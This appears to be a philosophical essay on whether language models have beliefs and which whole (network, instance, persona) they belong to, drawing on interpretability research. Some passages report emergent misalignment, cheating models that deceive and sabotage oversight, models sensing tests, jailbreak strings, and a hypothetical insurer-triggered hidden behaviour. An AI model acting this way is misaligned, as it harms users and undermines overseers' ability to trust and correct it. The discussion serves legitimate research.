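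A harder test was to predict choices of a kind that the formula had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted a common version of it to two of the three forms of rule and predicted choices under the third. They also fitted it to two subjects and predicted choices in the third, and then combined both tests. For the most capable models the ordering remained nearly perfect, and *z* still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models the predictions became much worse. (When the researchers inferred *z* from the likelihood answers alone, predictions for Werewolf from the other two subjects also suffered.)

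Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to agree to an equivalent instruction about screening. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model still has degrees of belief, because its choices in every form rise with the same hidden number, but that it doesn't follow the rule it was given for turning them into choices. Interpretationists have more trouble with this case, since their definition depends on predicting what a *rational* system would do. Risk aversion might make the reluctance to bet rational, but then we have to attribute to the model a preference that we know about only from the bets.

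For the best models, predictions from one stated probability were more than 90% as successful as predictions from all the other answers together. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about asking models how confident they are, at least for questions like these.

However, the hidden number can vary for the same case. With two of the models, Smolin and Wilder generated five passages of reasoning about each of thirty cases per subject and asked for a probability five times after each passage. The preceding passage accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a given case. Answers that followed the same passage as a decision usually predicted that decision better than answers that followed a different passage.

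### A risk calculator would pass

These experiments cover a small part of what we use beliefs to explain. Every question is about something that is either true or false, and every decision stands alone. In twelve of the thirteen decisions, the prompt also specifies the goal, so the results provide little evidence about the model's own desires. Most prompts ask for reasoning first, and a capable model could write down a probability each time and compare it with the threshold. Its answers would then be consistent because of a procedure visible in the text.

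A hospital calculator could add up points for age, diabetes and blood pressure, turn the total into a probability, and compare this with the threshold a doctor enters. It would do almost perfectly on the kidney questions, with its risk score as *z*. Few people would say the calculator *believes* the patient is ill. An interpretationist could say that it has one very thin belief, or that, as with a thermostat, talking about its beliefs adds nothing.

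The calculator can't play Werewolf. The language models' success in three unrelated subjects is stronger evidence of belief than a higher score in one subject would be, and success in a wider range of situations would be stronger still.

### Changing the conversation, the tools and the stakes

Friedman and Duede want researchers to study language models in this way before looking inside them. They treat a model's environment as a conversation. Researchers can vary it by changing the model's training or standing instructions, the wording and purpose of a request, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier exchange it can still read. The model's behaviour includes the tools it calls as well as what it writes. If a model put a patient's risk of kidney disease at 2% and then booked an urgent scan, the booking would give us a reason to doubt its answer that we couldn't get by asking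 more questions about probability.

They borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe test*, one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Sixteen consistent answers are a fairly severe test of whether one number underlies a model's choices, but a weak test of whether that number is a belief rather than something the model accepts for the exercise, because the stakes are never real and the evidence never changes.

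Friedman and Duede give the example of a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on topics such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the models' stated views and their choices shifted after they debated the subject or merely read about it. Friedman and Duede note that we can report this result without mentioning beliefs. They count that as an advantage, since engineers can act on the result without settling whether models have minds. But it also means that the behaviour alone doesn't require the psychological explanation.

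They accept that a model's behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and recommend drawing conclusions only about the settings researchers have tested. This is prudent, but it gives up much of the appeal of explaining behaviour by beliefs. We say that Hornsby's passenger thinks the bus goes to Westminster partly because this lets us predict what she would do in situations she has never been in.

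According to Friedman and Duede, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that findings about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. They imagine a module, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, that constrains what the brain does without being directly involved in its circuits of nerve cells. Researchers who recorded only which cells fired would never discover the module, even though they would need it to explain how the brain works.

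The example shows that one method of looking inside could miss something important, but not that every method would. If the module constrains the brain, removing or changing it must make some difference to what the brain does, and an experimenter could in principle find that difference. Cappelen and Dever's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because evidence can be useful without being necessary or sufficient, as fingerprints are for showing who broke into a house.

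### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything the person might say, but it does this only by searching a list.

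Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a claim he calls *psychologism*. The processing needn't be like ours. It would be chauvinistic to call Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films unintelligent because we learned that their minds worked differently. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up replies, don't count as intelligent.

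Earlier objections to defining mental states by behaviour did not extend to intelligence. Someone can pretend to be in pain, but a perfect pretence of intelligence would seem to require intelligence. The lookup machine is meant to be a counterexample, an unintelligent thing that behaves just as an intelligent one would.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if the person typed only a hundred words in the hour, and each could be any of a thousand, the machine would have to be prepared for 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that converses sensibly for an hour must therefore work some other way, which makes conversation good evidence of intelligence in practice. But this doesn't answer the objection to interpretationism, which is a claim about what beliefs *are* and implies that the machine would have beliefs if it existed.

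Some interpretationists will accept that. Others might say that the machine isn't really conversing, because it only repeats lines that someone else prepared. They would then be relying on a fact about where the replies come from, and so would already agree with Block that behaviour alone isn't enough.

Whether behaviour is enough also depends on the mental term. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) distinguishes "shallow" concepts, which apply to a system whatever its mechanism, from "deep" ones, which require a mechanism of a certain kind. Mental imagery is fairly deep. People with aphantasia report little or no imagery, yet many can tell whether two drawings show the same object rotated. We conclude that they do the task without imagery. Belief and desire are relatively shallow on this account, which would make behaviour better evidence for them than for pain or emotion.

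Even if belief is shallow, ordinary explanations by belief depend on a single state that affects many different responses, and the lookup machine has no such state. Its replies could consistently state that a bridge is closed, direct people another way and warn them, but each reply is a separate entry. Changing the entry that states that the bridge is closed would leave the warnings and directions unchanged. It would be true that the machine tends to warn people about closed bridges, but saying that it warned someone because it believed that the bridge was closed would suggest a state that it doesn't have.

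Smolin and Wilder asked each model for 24,000 answers, so a much smaller table would do for their experiment. It would fit on a phone, and a program that looked up a model's answers in it would get exactly the same scores as the model. The program would also do as well on the tests with new subjects and new forms of rule. Those tests check whether the formula predicts choices of a kind it wasn't fitted to, and the table already contains those choices. To tell the program from the model, a researcher would have to ask about a patient who isn't in the table.

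### When two mechanisms agree so far

Suppose one model estimates each patient's risk from her health, and another does the same unless her profile lists a particular insurer, in which case it recommends against screening. If none of the 500 profiles lists that insurer, the models will give the same answers, and no analysis of those answers could distinguish the two models.

We can put this in terms of probability. Let M₁ and M₂ be the two hypotheses about how a model works, and let *D* be the answers we have seen. If both hypotheses make *D* equally likely, then

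P(M₁ | *D*) / P(M₂ | *D*) = P(M₁) / P(M₂).

If we thought the honest mechanism was 99 times as likely as M₂ before the experiment, we should still think so afterwards, however many patients the experiment included. But suppose researchers then find a component that responds to insurers' names and affects the recommendation. If they were 50 times as likely to find it under M₂ as under the honest mechanism, the odds in favour of the honest mechanism fall from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

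An engineer could now test the model's behaviour by adding the insurer's name to a few profiles. That test would probably be decisive, but she might never have thought of it without the finding about the component. Internal evidence is most useful when nobody knows which new case to try, or when trying it would be dangerous. It also helps when the model can detect that it is being tested, a possibility that Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

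Looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve the problem. The component might be inactive for all 500 patients, so researchers who recorded activations only on those profiles could miss it just as easily. They would have to examine the weights or use more varied inputs.

### Predicting without explaining

Even a prediction that never failed might not explain the behaviour it predicts. Friedman and Duede describe research, which Duede took part in, showing that when models make things up, their text is measurably more like a story than their accurate text is. Readers can treat a story-like style as a warning sign, but the style doesn't explain the mistake, because making an invented answer sound less like a story wouldn't make it true.

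The hidden number in Smolin and Wilder's experiments could be like the style of the text in this respect. They inferred the number from some answers and used it to predict others, but didn't change it to see what would happen. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the models have beliefs.

Researchers could look for an explanation without examining the model's internals. They could add diabetes to a patient's profile, which should raise *z*, and check whether all sixteen answers change as the formula predicts. But diabetes might affect the recommendation by another route, so this isn't quite an intervention on the model's belief in Woodward's sense. The model may recommend screening because it has learned that doctors screen diabetics, without estimating anyone's risk. To test for this, the researchers could add that a reliable test last week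 found no kidney disease. If the model then put the risk near zero and still recommended screening, its belief about the disease wouldn't explain the recommendation.

A more direct method would be to find a direction in the activations that tracks *z* and change the activations along it without changing the profile. If the direction represented the model's degree of belief, a small increase along it should raise the model's stated probability, make the model more likely to accept each bet, and lead it to screen more patients at every threshold, all by about the amounts the formula gives.

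## In a language model, what is the whole whose behaviour is explained?

If we say that a model recommended screening because it believed the patient was ill, we attribute a belief to "the model". But the same network may be answering thousands of people at once. It may be producing a warning for one person that kidney disease is dangerous, and lines for another person's play in which a quack calls the disease harmless. We have to know what "the model" refers to before we can say whether it believes both claims.

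### The network and the conversation

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates for the whole whose behaviour is explained. They don't assume that language models literally have minds, since even someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction has to decide which outputs to interpret together.

The simplest candidate is the trained network, meaning its architecture and weights. Chalmers objects that the network is abstract, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit one set of beliefs and desires. A particular computer running the network is concrete, but it may handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between computers in New York, Texas and California.

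Many philosophers therefore prefer the *virtual instance*, which is the network as it runs in one conversation, whatever the hardware. People probably mean the virtual instance when they say that the model took *this* request to be harmful. Chalmers favours a *thread*, which continues even if a company switches the conversation to a different network.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these and holds that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. The network runs again for every token, and he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next. A person's memories and intentions last from one moment to the next, and he thinks a transcript contains too little to replace them.

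Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text passes between runs. The attention layers store vectors for earlier tokens in a *cache*, and later runs use them. In Llama 3 70B, the run at token 101 has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens through this cache, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of them carry something like an intention, such as Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" so that it rhymes with "grab it".

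This doesn't quite answer Birch, because the same network can rebuild the cache from the transcript, and companies usually do this when they move a conversation between computers. However, Beckmann and Butlin also changed the cache while leaving the transcript alone. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious, then altered the stored vectors for its own earlier words along one direction. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten with the original cache, and a "language model" every time with the altered one. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the cache affects what the model says next even when the transcript stays the same.

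The cache also counts against treating a thread as the whole. If a company switches networks after the words "His hunger", the new network has to build its own cache, and may plan to end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". The old intention would have disappeared for no reason, so Beckmann and Butlin think the conversation would involve two minds, one after the other.

The virtual instance seems the right subject for explaining a single refusal. It is less helpful for explaining why a model's manner changes halfway through a conversation, or why its answers in thousands of separate conversations are so similar. We might explain these by referring to a character that the network portrays, provided the character is more than a loose description of the answers.

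### Finding a trait in the activations

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a method for finding *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

Suppose the trait is cruelty. The researcher has the model answer the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to be cruel and one to avoid cruelty. She averages the activations at some layer for each group of answers and subtracts:

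*v* = *m*(cruel) − *m*(kind).

She can then steer the model with *v* to make its answers more or less cruel, or monitor its activity along *v* during a conversation.

To predict what training on new data will do, she can compare each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same question. If *h*ᵢ is the model's activation vector for training answer *i*, and *h*ᵢ′ is the one for its own answer, the average difference along *v* over *n* questions is

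(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ′)·*v* / |*v*|.

A large positive value predicts that training on this data will make the model crueller. She can calculate it before any training takes place.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Runjin Chen and colleagues found vectors for seven traits in two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Chen's team focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, but also examined optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. They could use the vectors to predict how training on narrow tasks would change the models' personalities, and could induce or suppress those changes by steering. Several traits often shifted together during training, so they were not fully separate.

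### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to do something bad in one narrow area sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to express hostility to humans and give violent advice. Training on secure code had no such effect.

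*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. When someone asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find out why, these OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured the features' activity on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Adding the most effective feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment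 in the models given the bad training.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

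Bad training doesn't always have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but no general malice.

### Explaining an assistant by its character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation of these results in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text written by and about people, a network has to learn what different characters would say. On their account, later training refines its portrayal of one character, which they call the Assistant, and the Assistant's traits largely explain how the resulting product behaves. They think ascribing beliefs and goals to the Assistant is as sensible as ascribing them to a character in a novel, though ascribing them to the network may be a mistake.

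On this account, we can predict what an example will teach a model by asking what sort of character would have given that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to put a security flaw in code when nobody asked for it. If the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and we treat each answer as independent evidence, one such answer raises the odds to 1 to 50 and three raise them to 8 to 1. But if the user asked for insecure code, a helpful programmer would supply it too, so the odds would barely change.

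Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training examples prevents the broad misalignment. The training answers are the same with or without the request, so learning to write insecure code can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that what an answer implies about the character matters. Marks and colleagues still think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only updates the odds on different characters.

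The Assistant's character doesn't explain all of a model's behaviour either. Language models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C and has a scientist in the story say so. The scientist's personality doesn't explain the error, so we have to mention the novelist's belief. They also suggest that the nonsense strings that make a model comply with harmful requests work by disrupting the network's portrayal of the Assistant.

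Marks and colleagues say that text would count against the persona selection model if it served some purpose other than portraying a character, as when a novelist hides coded messages in the dialogue. Nothing could count against the model if every uncharacteristic answer were treated as a bad portrayal.

Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose its next task. Heads meant working out the odds of a dice roll, a task Claude tends to choose when given the option, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the network gave heads and tails roughly even odds in most versions of this test. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected words that were supposed to be the user's. They don't think such results settle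 whether anything besides the Assistant has goals.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possible cause of emergent misalignment, that harmful training damages a network's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful answers while preserving how it answers questionnaires in the voices of different characters. If the Assistant still became malicious, the collapse of distinctions between characters wouldn't be needed to explain the change.

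### Is each character a separate mind?

If characters have stable traits, perhaps they are the subjects of beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character that recurs, rather than a role that a model plays briefly. They describe a study by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as "librarian" and "ghost", and compared the average activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles in one model, while the same share took 8 and 19 directions in the other two. In each model, the direction with the most variation ran from roles like the helpful assistant to fantastical ones.

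Some long conversations move a model's activations away from the assistant end until the model claims to be conscious. Chalmers calls the character that makes this claim "Aura". Lu and colleagues could make Aura disappear by limiting how far the activations moved in that direction.

On what Beckmann and Butlin call the *instance-persona view*, such a conversation involves two minds, first the assistant's and then Aura's. The advantage is that each mind has fairly coherent values, so its beliefs and desires predict what it will say. The drawback is that Aura would begin its existence with access to everything in the assistant's cache. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848. His friends said that he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and we normally think of him as one man whose character changed.

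The *model-persona view* instead identifies a mind with the mechanisms in a network that produce a given persona, wherever they are active. Suppose a user loses her account and gets the same model to become Aura again. She would naturally say she had recovered the old Aura. But the new Aura remembers nothing of her, and two conversations could give Aura contradictory beliefs at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is imperfect because a person who changes her mind can usually remember what she used to think.

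The model-persona view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, so that we can tell when the same persona has returned. Evidence for such boundaries is limited, and Beckmann and Butlin regard both persona views and the virtual instance view as serious candidates.

The whole we refer to can differ between explanations. We might explain a refusal by what happened in one conversation, a similarity between thousands of refusals by the Assistant's character, and a miscounted letter by the network's limitations. But we can't assume that a finding about one whole applies to another. Oscar Gilg and colleagues found a direction that, when a model was in its usual persona, was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the direction became strongly active for phishing. Its activity therefore reflects what the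 current persona prefers, and a researcher who recorded it under the evil persona would learn little about what the Assistant wants.

### Does a cruelty vector only rename cruelty?

In a play by Molière, a student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. Explaining a cruel answer with a cruelty vector can look just as empty. The researcher found the vector by subtracting the activations for kind answers from those for cruel ones, so the activations for cruel answers lie further along it by construction.

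Showing that the vector also distinguishes new cruel answers from new kind ones would not help, because a probe can do that without finding anything the model uses. Steering is better evidence, because if the vector were only a name for the behaviour, adding it to the network couldn't change the model's answers. Beckmann and Butlin add that steering with persona vectors works best in the middle layers and hardly at all in the last ones, which suggests that the vectors aren't just records of words the model is about to write. But steering alone doesn't show that the vector contributed to an answer the model gave without being steered.

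We should also discount results that the search guaranteed. Wang and colleagues chose their ten features because adding them made GPT-4o misaligned on the 44 test questions, so we learn nothing further from that effect. We learn more from the finding that subtracting the features suppresses misalignment in the models with bad training, where nobody had added them.

A chemist who isolates morphine from opium can measure how much a new batch contains and predict how strongly it will put people to sleep, which she couldn't do if she had only named opium's power to do so. A persona vector is similarly useful if researchers can use it to predict how a model will change when trained on data they didn't use to find the vector. The prediction is most impressive when the data look harmless, since anyone could guess that training on openly cruel answers might make a model cruel. Wang and colleagues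 say that the toxic persona feature sometimes let them detect that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the model's answers to their test questions showed it.

Effects on other kinds of behaviour also help to answer the objection. If "cruelty vector" were only a name for cruel answers to the original questions, we would have no reason to expect that changing the vector would affect advice about money or medicine. When it does, we learn that one internal state contributes to several kinds of behaviour that could have had separate causes.

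*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers the charge of circularity more directly, by finding a set of directions before any misaligned model exists. It calls this the difference between "a pre-existing cause and a post-hoc descriptor". Finding the directions early doesn't by itself show that they cause anything, so the study also intervenes on them and compares the results with those of intervening on random directions.

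The vector might still represent a villain's way of talking rather than cruelty. An engineer could test this by adding the vector and asking the model for the dose of a medicine. If the model gave the correct dose rudely, the vector would mostly represent style. If it recommended a dangerous dose in a friendly tone, "cruelty" would be a better description.

### States that a model can put into words

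A persona vector tells us about a character's traits, but much of what we explain by beliefs depends on what the character has noticed or is thinking about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activations *h* would affect the activations at the final layer, for the same token and later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts to get a matrix

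*J* = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*.

The matrix *U* turns the final activations into scores for tokens. Each row of *UJ* gives a direction that tends to make the model say a certain token, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to mention something from effects peculiar to one text. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the activations that a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, can produce. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

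Most of the work was on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on fifty questions gave the expected answer 70% of the time.

A harder test is whether many different operations can use the same state. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. Across a wider set of subjects, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength.

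They also divided the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. On questions that took two steps of reasoning, swapping the part inside changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the part outside. The latter figure fell to 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. The model's reasoning on these questions therefore seems to depend mainly on the J-space.

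Other tasks hardly depend on it. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists think exists in the brain. On that theory, we have conscious access to information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. They also point out that the brain's workspace relies on loops of activity, which a language model lacks within a single run.

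### Could availability mark the whole's own states?

This suggests that a state might belong to the whole model if the model can report it and use it for many different tasks, and to a part otherwise. The proposal fits the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which shapes what we see but isn't available for reasoning. Likewise, if swapping out "harmful" in the refusing model's J-space changed whether the model refused, how it described the request and what it advised the user to do, we would have good reason to say that the model itself had taken the request to be harmful.

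But we attribute many states to a whole person that she can't report. A skilled typist may be unable to say where the letters are on the keyboard, and a cruel person may sincerely deny being cruel. Similarly, it is natural to say that the model knew to continue in Spanish, even though continuing in Spanish didn't depend on the J-space. Dennett's second sense of "aware" also allows a person to be aware of something without being able to report it.

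Refusals might work like the Spanish continuation. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour could bypass the J-space, and presumably a practised refusal could too. On the availability proposal, it would then be wrong to say the model refused because it took the request to be harmful. That seems too strict if the model still distinguished dangerous requests from questions about trapped nerves.

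Availability also comes in degrees. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the method misses some of the model's representations. Any boundary would therefore need a threshold, and we would have to choose it rather than discover it by experiment. This isn't a fatal objection, since people also choose the age at which someone becomes a senior citizen.

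A more serious problem is that we can't tell from a state's availability which whole it belongs to. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active directions in the J-space, the model used less emotional and sensory language about both itself and imaginary people. The J-space evidently contains material for describing other minds as well as the Assistant's.

Later training seems to tie the network more closely to the Assistant. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, directions for "unsafe" and "dangerous" became active while the trained assistant was still processing the message. Before that training, the directions active at that point were for words like "pain" and "now". The trained assistant also often had directions for "fictional" and "disclaimer" active just before it spoke as another character.

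If "poison" is active in the J-space while a model writes a thriller, the murderer may be considering poison, or the Assistant may be worried about describing it. The state would be widely available in either case, so a researcher could test the two readings by removing it and seeing whether the murderer chooses another weapon or the Assistant stops adding warnings.
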